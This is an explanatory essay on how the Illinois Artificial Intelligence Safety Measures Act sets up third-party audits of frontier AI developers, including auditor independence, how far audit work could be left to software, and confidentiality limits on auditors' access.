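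The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* rules out an AI system as the auditor. The auditor must be a third party with experience employing or contracting with technical experts, and neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The Act's definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, but not software. The audit report must list the personnel involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

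The Act is much less specific about who must do the work behind that signature. A firm can have experience of employing experts without having experts examine this particular developer, so one with a single lead auditor and very good software might satisfy that wording. The firm would also have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may require more human work. But auditing frontier AI is barely a profession yet, and a column in The Korea Times (2026) points out that the Act creates no licence, certification, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors.

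Whoever writes the standards will therefore strongly influence how much may be left to software. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* suggests that the responsible state agency could issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

Software could make some audit judgments on its own. Suppose a developer's framework promises a safety test before every release, and the developer has made 5,000 internal and public releases in a year. Software could compare every release with the test records, while human auditors would probably read only a sample. If the software found 40 mismatches, and the auditors examined those and accepted the rest, the software alone would have judged the other 4,960 releases.

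The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to carry them out. Records can show that an executive has formal authority to stop a release, but an auditor would probably have to interview colleagues to find out whether they would obey that executive the day before a profitable launch. Neither software nor an auditor can easily check compliance with a vague promise. The NYU centre gives the example of a framework that says the developer "may also solicit external expert input", which the developer would satisfy whether or not it sought any.

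Confidentiality may limit auditors' use of software more than the Act's wording does. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that rigorous third-party verification requires deep, secure access to non-public information. The Illinois Act gives auditors access to the materials they reasonably need, but lets developers restrict copying and require auditors to work on site. An auditor might therefore be unable to upload the documents to its own software and have to use a system the developer hosts. The developer would then control a tool meant to check its work. The ban on financial interests may not prevent this, since it does not clearly cover an auditor that merely uses or buys access to the developer's model.

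The Act gives no presumption of compliance to developers that use approved software. Its equivalence rule lets a developer comply by following designated federal rules, but those rules must also require independent third-party audits. If Illinois later approved compliance software, a developer could offer the software's results to the auditor as evidence. The lead auditor would still have to decide how far to trust them before signing the report.
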